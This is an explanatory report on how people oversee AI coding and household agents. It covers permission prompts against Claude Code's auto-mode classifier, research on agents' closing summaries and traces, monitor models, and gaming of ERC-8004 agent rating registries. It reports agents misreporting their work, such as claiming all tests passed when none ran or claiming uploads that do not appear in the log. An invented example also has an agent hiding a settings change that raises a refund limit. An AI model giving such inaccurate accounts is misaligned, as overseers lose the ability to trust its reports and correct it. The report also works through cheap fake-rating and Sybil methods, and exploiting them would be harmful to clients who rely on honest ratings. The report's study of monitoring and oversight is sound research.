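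A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of commands were harmless, a careful reader would approve about 97% of commands. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

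The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The table, calculated from the published totals, shows how their decisions overlap.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), almost no more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

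The testers had no code of their own to lose, so real developers may be more careful, although deadlines may make them less so. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, which probably raised the classifier's score more than the testers'. Most importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate makes it unlikely that the classifier scored well by blocking too much, but that rate comes from a different set of actions.

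Even with these doubts, the gap is too large for the set-up alone to explain. The study is good evidence that a person who has already clicked through dozens of prompts is a poor safeguard.

### Harm in real sessions

The second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

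This is much weaker evidence than the tester study. Users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might choose manual approval for that reason, and manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe. The grader was a model, and the company that ran the study sells the product.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each group the safety system flagged. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, to use invented figures, serious unrequested harm would have turned up in 0.063% of all manual sessions (1% of 6.3%) and 0.072% of all auto sessions (3% of 2.4%), and auto mode would look slightly worse.

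### What outsiders found

Independent research supports the claim that people pay less attention to permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true figure is probably higher, since people don't like to admit this.

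In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of these submissions in their early reviews and 36.8% in their later ones, and they put less effort into comments as time went on. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general.

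*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most relevant contrast. In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each participant had one of three kinds of control.

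| Control | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participants set their own rules first (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People asked to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They answered only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language. But nearly nine in ten let the assistant phone the airport, a harmless extra they may have welcomed, so approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake.

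The second row resembles auto mode, but auto mode handles risky actions differently. Yan's model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code's classifier blocks a risky action first, so a distracted user can't carelessly approve it unless she looks for it or the blocks accumulate.

Setting rules in advance worked worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, which slightly weakens the comparison. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, though they were not equally protected.

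The classifier did much worse in its first independent test than in Anthropic's own. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which it was clear what the user wanted but not how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because some were of a kind the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. The researchers don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the test came out in April, and the current version may do better. But unclear requests are common in real work, and they also accounted for most of the misses in Anthropic's own test.

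Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found that the classifier missed 12% of its simulated attacks, and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. In a prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with no automatic check, so the result mostly reflects how well the models themselves resisted those attacks.

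Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

### Why people read plans

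Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, about 13 times the rate for single permission prompts. The difference is partly because the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and invites the developer to say what to change. Many rejections may therefore be ordinary revision requests unrelated to safety.

Developers are also likely to review plans more carefully than commands. A session may have one plan and a hundred commands. The Kestrel developer can judge a plan against what she wanted, but to judge a command she has to work out what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Of the 290 reports of agents damaging files that the paper examined, 31 involved a prompt that didn't give the user enough information to decide, and 80 involved a user who had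 turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. A plan also arrives before any work exists, when changing course is easiest.

A plan doesn't list every command that will follow. The first option for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so one considered decision can lead to hours of work that nobody watches. Anthropic didn't plant a dangerous step in any plan in its tester study, so the 39% isn't evidence that people would catch one.

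### Does experience build trust?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, is the best evidence on how people's supervision changes with use. At that time Claude Code still asked for approval by default, so automatic approval was the user's own choice. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

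Anthropic interprets this as "a steady accumulation of trust" combined with active monitoring, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. Data on the company's own employees provide some support for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Calibrated trust should grow with reliability in this way.

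But the figures would look much the same if people had simply grown tired of prompts, as many in Salerno's survey had. The figures also compare newcomers with people who stayed for 750 sessions, and users who had bad experiences with the agent may have left before then. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste.

The interruptions are also weak evidence of vigilance. When Claude classified the reasons for them, the most common was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who approve each action can object at the prompt, while those who approve everything automatically can only interrupt, so the change of mode alone would cause some increase in interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere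 else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The study therefore shows that people rely on the agent more as they use it, which fits the view that use comes before trust, but it doesn't show that this reliance is justified. Since August it has also become harder to learn anything from the mode people use, because most people who now run Claude Code in auto mode did not choose it.

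### What is left to see

A permission prompt lets the developer stop an action and shows her what the agent is about to do. In auto mode, the classifier has taken over most of the blocking, but nothing fully replaces the advance notice. She still sees "auto mode on" in the status bar and a notification after a block. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, the classifier blocked something in only about 10% of sessions.

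When a session has no blocks, the user can't tell from the screen whether Claude did nothing dangerous or the classifier missed something. Suppose one session in 100 contains a dangerous action. If the classifier misses 11% of such actions, as in the tester study, about one in 900 sessions without blocks contains one. If it misses 81%, as in Ji and colleagues' test, about one in 120 does.

The status bar's claim that a classifier reviews risky actions comes from the company that also makes the agent. Developers can easily check part of this claim by following Anthropic's instructions to start a session with a log, have Claude run a harmless command and confirm that the classifier received it. A single developer can't test how well the classifier judges, and another vendor could display the same words with a much worse check, or with none.

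In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of developers wanted a lasting record of what the agent did, 56.1% wanted finer control over what it may touch, and 45.8% wanted to know what it had accessed. Yet 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of text. A longer record would help developers investigate problems afterward, but many might not read it while the agent is working.

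Limits on what the agent can reach are easier to verify than a classifier's judgement. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files they can change. The Kestrel developer could test this by asking the agent to write a file outside the permitted folders and checking that the attempt fails. For changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

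## Checking a finished job: traces, summaries and evidence

When Claude Code stops work, the Kestrel developer can no longer approve or block its actions. She has to decide whether the job is done, usually from the result, a summary the agent wrote and an action trace. A family whose agent has booked a trip to Lisbon similarly has a reservation, a message confirming it and perhaps a list of the pages the agent opened.

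| | Where it comes from | What it can establish | What it costs to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The agent's work, which the user can try out | Whether the work holds up under the tests someone runs | A lot for anything the user tests, nothing for the rest |
| Summary | The AI model writes it | What the agent presents as done | One false sentence |
| Action trace | The software around the model logs each action | Which actions the agent took, and in what order | Tampering with the log |

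The trace on the user's screen often mixes actions logged by the software with descriptions written by the model, and those descriptions can be as wrong as any summary.

### What summaries leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' closing summaries with their logs. It uses a public collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers, with 355,942 logged actions. An AI model split each summary into separate claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. In the 5,115 sessions with both a summary and a log, the average summary referred to 9.4% of its session's logged actions.

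Summaries normally leave out most of an agent's actions, and this is not a warning sign. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims, so a typical summary could have covered at most 7% of the log even if every claim was accurate. Developers don't want a sentence for every action. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, summaries left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

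About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as "all tests pass". Users most need to check these claims, but a list of actions often can't confirm them. The researchers compared 99 claims with the logs by hand and found support for 36. They had deliberately drawn the 99 from different categories, so this is not the rate for summaries in general. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files for text and had not run any tests. Another reported uploading its changes, but its log contained no upload command.

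An AI model judged 66 of the same 99 claims to be supported. It agreed with the researchers only slightly more often than chance, and most of its errors favoured the agent. A user who asks a second model whether a summary is true may therefore get a lenient answer.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether summaries follow what the agent planned instead of what it did. They took the share of a summary's steps that appear in the plan, in the same order, and subtracted the equivalent share for the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. If its summary is "edited the file, ran the tests", both steps are in the plan and one is in the log:

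2/2 − 1/2 = +0.5

A positive number means the summary is closer to the plan. The median was exactly zero, so summaries were not generally closer to the plan, but they tended to be closer to it the more agents departed from it (correlation 0.55). Departures were common, and agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average. The measure is coarse, because it sorts every action into one of six types and most summaries have few claims. It also can't show why the drift occurs. Still, a developer who knows that a job departed from its plan has good reason to check the log instead of the summary.

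Some agents also display their reasoning as they work, but this text is of limited use for checking their summaries. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, so developers were probably seeing shortened versions. Fuller reasoning would not be conclusive either. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that its GPT-6 Astra model's ability to control its written reasoning "reduces the trustworthiness" of that reasoning as a way to detect misalignment. OpenAI still monitors the reasoning, along with everything else the model does, when its own staff use the model. This makes sense because the reasoning may still contain evidence of misbehavior, even if finding none proves little.

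### Reading the trace

A user who distrusts the summary can check the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. Its trace contains a plan, a description of each action, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

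In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any time. Adding a pizza to an online cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. The trace listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. Collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site went wrong in five of ten attempts, usually because the agent didn't scroll down to the relevant section.

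The third task was to work out how much a family with two small children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts failed. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Participants found the trace long and repetitive. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" and carried on after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

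In the second study, participants judged whether a finished answer was right using three shorter displays, with the original long trace still available beside each. The flowchart showed the agent's steps. The cited text explained the answer in a paragraph linked to screenshots. The checklist gave the requirements for a correct answer, then the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
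|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations support the same conclusion. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that searching a staff directory was a sensible step without showing that the agent misread it.

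In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. They judged 77% of answers correctly, versus 73%. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, versus 3.6.

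The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary trace or the new display. The entire gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. They were more confident about the errors they missed when they used the new display. With only 12 participants, these results are imprecise. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a benefit that hurried users would get.

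The display's checklist probably explains part of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed in the trace to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick that looked like an independent check.

### Confidence in work with a hidden defect

Users can also ignore the agent's account and test the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that named the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

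Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they left a defect in place as when they fixed it, so it was of little use for detecting the remaining defects.

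Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers followed each of the 71 tasks through the steps that a successful check requires.

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

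(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check, one of them by reading and editing the code.)

The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code, without testing any specific behavior. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. A test with a €50 charge and a €50 refund would reveal the error, because the code would return €50 instead of zero. The supplied example would not reveal it, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge.

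Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, though it may make people more comfortable with them.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though they were about as confident as before. A visible failure seemed to help for a shorter time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. Still, the pattern fits the robo-adviser experiment, where one known result affected trust far more than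 a seal did.

Four of the six tasks contained a defect, probably a much higher share than a developer would meet in ordinary work. People who expect agents to succeed may check even less. But the tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Participants fixed 75% of the instances of the easiest defect and 8% of the hardest, so the overall fix rate depends on which defects the researchers chose.

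### A monitor that points to the evidence

The people in these studies mostly needed to be shown the one choice worth examining. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a second AI model, the monitor, to point it out. For a finished session, the method works as follows.

1. Ordinary software, with no AI model, splits the record into pieces of evidence. Each keeps its original wording, an identifier and its place in the record.
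2. The software groups the pieces into behaviours. A behaviour consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied.
3. It groups related behaviours by task and links the groups, so that the monitor can follow one matter through a long session.
4. The monitor reads this material and picks the decision that the user most needs to confirm. It describes the decision, its practical effect and the question for the user, and cites one or two pieces of evidence.

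For example, an agent asked to keep saved data may delete files while tidying up at the end of a session. The monitor should report the deletion and cite the log entry that contains the command, so the user can read one entry instead of the whole trace.

The researchers built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, with 100 cases of each of three kinds. In the first kind, they removed requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor had to find the choices in the code that the remaining text didn't specify. In the second, they altered five behaviours in a program so that it contradicted its documentation but still passed its tests. In the third, they took real sessions from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to find the decision that provoked the objection.

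Eight models served as monitors, first with the raw material and then with the organised evidence. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the best model located the evidence.

| What the monitor had to find | Raw material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the documentation left open | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Altered behaviour that passed the tests | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| The decision a real user objected to | 0.55 | 0.61 |

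In the last row, the best monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61 of 100 sessions. Describing the decision correctly was harder. Seven of the eight models did this better with organised evidence, but the best score rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

The researchers also measured false alarms for three of the models. They gave each model 50 real sessions with a decision worth reporting and 50 without. The last column below also assumes that one session in ten contains such a decision.

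| Monitor, with organised evidence | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't | Chance that an alert is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 27% |

An alert from GPT-5.6 Luna would be almost uninformative, since 10% of sessions would deserve one anyway. GLM-5.3 is more useful, but nearly three in four of its alerts would be false and it would miss almost half of the important decisions. Organising the evidence helped. With the raw material, GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the sessions it should have and 36% of those it shouldn't have.

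The remaining errors are mainly errors of judgement. For the same three models, the researchers examined every case in which the monitor failed to identify the decision a user had objected to, and found that the monitor had the relevant evidence each time. Improving the search for evidence would therefore help little in these cases, but a more capable model might help a lot, and newer models have already come out.

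Sun and colleagues also built the method into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and ran each of five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, Codex had to verify that a program could reach an online service. All four checks passed, but only because the program reused a saved response. Codex reported that the checks had passed when it worked without the added review, but with the review it reported that nobody had verified a live connection. In another task, Codex without the review chose a model that had gained 3.33 percentage points in accuracy. With the review, it discovered that some of that model's training examples came from the data used to measure accuracy, and it kept the original model.

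In these five cases, Codex reviewed its own work with a checklist and tools for finding evidence. The results suggest that an agent reports more honestly when it has to look at the evidence first. They don't test an independent monitor, which would have to work even when the agent's own judgement had failed. Five pairs of single runs also can't show how often the review would help.

### What experienced reviewers look for

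Software teams already have reviewers who accept or reject finished work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners who review code, across 31 countries, and asked each the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

| Reviewers who | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Take account of how well the author, or the person prompting the AI, knows that part of the code | 72.5% | 44.1% |
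| Take account of the size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Consider tests of the risky behaviour sufficient for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The most common cue for human-written code was the author's track record, used by 77.9% of reviewers. For AI-written code, the closest substitute was the expertise of the person who prompted it, used by 57.5%. Only 32.3% relied on the AI tool's reputation. Reviewers apparently want a person who understands the change and can answer for it. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% pause a review of AI-written code, twice the share for human-written code.

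They also ranked review activities by time spent. Understanding the description ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, and running the code ranked higher. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." This is sensible, because an agent can write the code, the tests and the description, and all three may contain the same misunderstanding. If the Kestrel developer asks for refunds "to the nearest euro" when she means the nearest cent, the agent's tests will probably confirm that the code rounds to the nearest euro.

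The survey records what reviewers say they do, so it is better evidence of which checks experts consider worthwhile than of how often they make them. Reviewers may be less careful in practice. Yu and colleagues tracked real reviews and found that people approved more of agents' code over time. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Labels attributing changes to AI had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex.

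A family can check a trip in a similar way by comparing the dates, names and baggage allowance in the airline's confirmation with what they asked for. This works because the airline's record doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

### One summary checked against its trace

Suppose the Kestrel developer asked Claude Code to stop rounding refunds down and reminded it that the shop must never refund more than a customer paid. The agent's summary contains four claims. The session is invented, but the mismatch over the tests copies the real case that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found.

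| Claim in the summary | What is in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed the rounding in the refund code." | One edit to the refund file | The edit happened, but only a test can show that it works |
| "All tests pass." | A text search through the test files, and no test run | Unsupported |
| "No other files changed." | An edit to a settings file, raising the limit for refunds without staff approval from €100 to €250 | False |
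| "Uploaded the change." | An upload command that succeeded | Supported |

She can fill in this table in a few minutes by searching the log for edits, test commands and uploads, without reading all 59 actions. A monitor should report decisions like the edit to the settings, along with the log entry and a question: "Did you want refunds of up to €250 to go out without staff approval?" She didn't, so she restores the old limit.

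Next she runs the tests herself, and they pass. She still has to check the requirement that the shop never refunds too much, and none of the tests covers it. She picks a set of three luggage tags that costs €20. A customer who returns one tag should get a third of the price, €6.666…, which the old code rounded down to €6.66. The new code rounds it to €6.67, as she asked. But if the customer returns the three tags one at a time, the refunds add up to:

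3 × €6.67 = €20.01

The shop would pay back a cent more than it received. Neither the summary nor the log would have revealed this, because the agent made exactly the change it described. She asks it to calculate the last refund as the remainder of the price, €20.00 − €13.34 = €6.66, and to add a test for three separate returns. This time she looks for the test run in the log before she accepts the work.

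## Ratings after the job: the ERC-8004 registries

A user who has checked an agent's work knows something useful to the agent's next client. Online shops pass on this kind of knowledge through reviews, which one company collects and polices. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for keeping agents' identities and reviews in a public database that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025, and the system went live on 29 January 2026.

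The database is a blockchain, which means many independent computers keep identical copies. Anyone can add an entry by paying a small fee, and nobody can quietly change or delete an old one. Users act through accounts, and whoever holds an account's private key controls it. Opening an account is free and requires no name, so one person can open thousands. Ethereum is a large blockchain that also runs programs called smart contracts. BNB Smart Chain and Base work much the same way but charge lower fees.

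ERC-8004 consists of three registries, each of which is a smart contract:

- The **Identity Registry** gives each agent a number and records who owns it.
- The **Reputation Registry** stores ratings from clients.
- The **Validation Registry** is meant to store verdicts from independent checkers. A checker might redo the job, for example, and lose a deposit if it reports falsely.

The checks are meant to be stricter when the stakes are higher. Ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis would need independent validation. ERC-8004 does not handle payments or prices, as Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* notes.

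### From registration to the next client

Suppose the household agent needs an English translation of the rental contract for the family's Lisbon flat, and Tern, a fictional translation agent, offers one for 50 cents.

1. Tern's developer registers it with the Identity Registry. The registry creates a token, a digital title deed that the developer can keep or sell, and the token's number identifies Tern. The token links to a file with Tern's name, description and service addresses. This file is the developer's own statement, and the registry doesn't check that he controls a domain.
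2. The household agent looks for translators, reads Tern's file and asks the Reputation Registry for a summary of its ratings. It chooses which reviewers and which kind of rating to count, and receives a plain average.
3. It sends Tern the contract and pays, perhaps through x402, a protocol for small payments between programs. The payment leaves a public record.
4. After checking the translation, it submits a rating of 80. It can add up to two tags, such as "quality", and a link to a file with details of the job and the payment.
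5. The next client's summary includes the 80. The household agent can withdraw its rating, but the entry stays visible. Anyone, including Tern's developer, can attach a reply.

The contract bars only an agent's owner and operators from rating it. An earlier draft on Ethereum's standards site limited scores to a range of 0 to 100 and required the agent to authorise each reviewer. The live contract has neither limit. Requiring authorisation would have stopped strangers from rating Tern, but it would also have let Tern refuse to authorise a client who was likely to complain.

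### How many registered agents work

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
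| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract calls the listed services "live", but the researchers counted every service that a file declared and did not check whether it answered. The share of working agents may therefore be even lower. However, a working agent failed the test if one field in its file had the wrong label.

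Many registrations are empty. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file, and on Base 37% had none. The same description of a trading agent appeared on 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Bulk registration can be innocent, since some platforms register agents for their users. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to different accounts.

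Registrations have grown quickly since May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 by October. ASPERN, a tracking site, counts 941,317, perhaps because it covers more networks, but could read a file for only 22% of them. In May, about 57% of the agents on the three blockchains had a valid file, so the newer registrations may be even less likely to have one.

The Validation Registry was not in use on the three blockchains in May, and it is still missing from the official set of contracts. Its developers withdrew it to rework it with specialists in secure hardware, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026). Singh works for Alchemy, which sells blockchain infrastructure. In June, the Pocket Network Foundation and its partners proposed an extension, *ERC-8294*, that would let clients demand verdicts from several checkers run by different operators, according to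 *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026). The extension's discussion page lists open questions, such as how checkers should quote their prices. For now, clients who consult the official registries have only ratings to judge an agent by.

### Scores without a common scale

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for using an average rating as a trust signal. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, no one must be able to move the average at will with a few hostile ratings, each rating must come from a real job, and faking a score must cost more than the faker could gain. They conclude that the Reputation Registry meets none of these conditions.

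A rating can be any number, and reviewers choose their own tags. Of the 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum, the median was 4 but a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 732 entries recorded an agent's revenue. Averaging entries on such different scales gives a meaningless score, such as 580 for a 4 out of 5, an 86 out of 100 and $1,650 in revenue.

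Counting only ratings with one tag would exclude the revenue figures but still mix the two review scales. Quicknode's website for browsing the registries counts only ratings between 0 and 100 whose tags are on an approved list. If "review" were on that list, a rating of 4 out of 5 would still count as 4 out of 100.

### Three fake ratings for less than a cent

Suppose Tern has three honest ratings of 80, and many clients hire only agents that average at least 90. Its developer uses other accounts to submit three ratings of 100:

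(3 × 80 + 3 × 100) / 6 = 540 / 6 = 90

At the median prices in the table, this costs 0.81 cents on Base, 1.3 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 16.5 cents on Ethereum. The developer needs only one extra account, because the registry lets the same account rate an agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

If ratings can't exceed 100, raising the average of n existing ratings from m to t takes n × (t − m) / (100 − t) fake ratings, rounded up. With 300 honest ratings of 80, Tern would need 300 fakes to reach 90, which would cost 81 cents on Base. Few agents are that well protected. The average rated agent had two ratings on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BNB Smart Chain. On all three, the median agent needed just one fake rating of 100 to reach 90, counting only ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100.

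The contract accepts ratings from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so a single rating of 120 would raise Tern's average from 80 to 90: (240 + 120) / 4 = 90. A competitor could also use this to ruin an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of one fake rating there. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that fake ratings cost too little. But a forger gains only from the extra clients a better score attracts, and that gain is small when an agent has earned only 70 cents. Larger payments would make the problem worse, because the cost of a rating doesn't depend on the price of the job.

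### Ratings without a job

A reviewer can attach a reference to a payment or task, but Xiong and colleagues found neither in 98.7% of the ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain.

Some reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses, to any recipient. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test would miss clients who paid another way or used a free service, but it is also lenient, since one such transfer to anyone was enough to pass.

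### One person behind many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. In a rating system, someone can open dozens of accounts and review an agent from each. An agent's owner can also use a new account to get around the ban on rating their own agent.

Funding records reveal some of these accounts. A new account can't pay fees until it receives funds, so Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on back to a starting account. They flagged reviewers who shared a starting account, even if the reviewers were on different blockchains, and removed all their ratings.

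| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some flagged reviewers may be independent, since an exchange may send coins to many customers from one account, and a service may pay the fees for its users' reviews. The researchers excluded funding by smart contracts but don't mention excluding exchanges. Their method also misses some coordinated accounts. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract. Each of them rated ten agents 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more.

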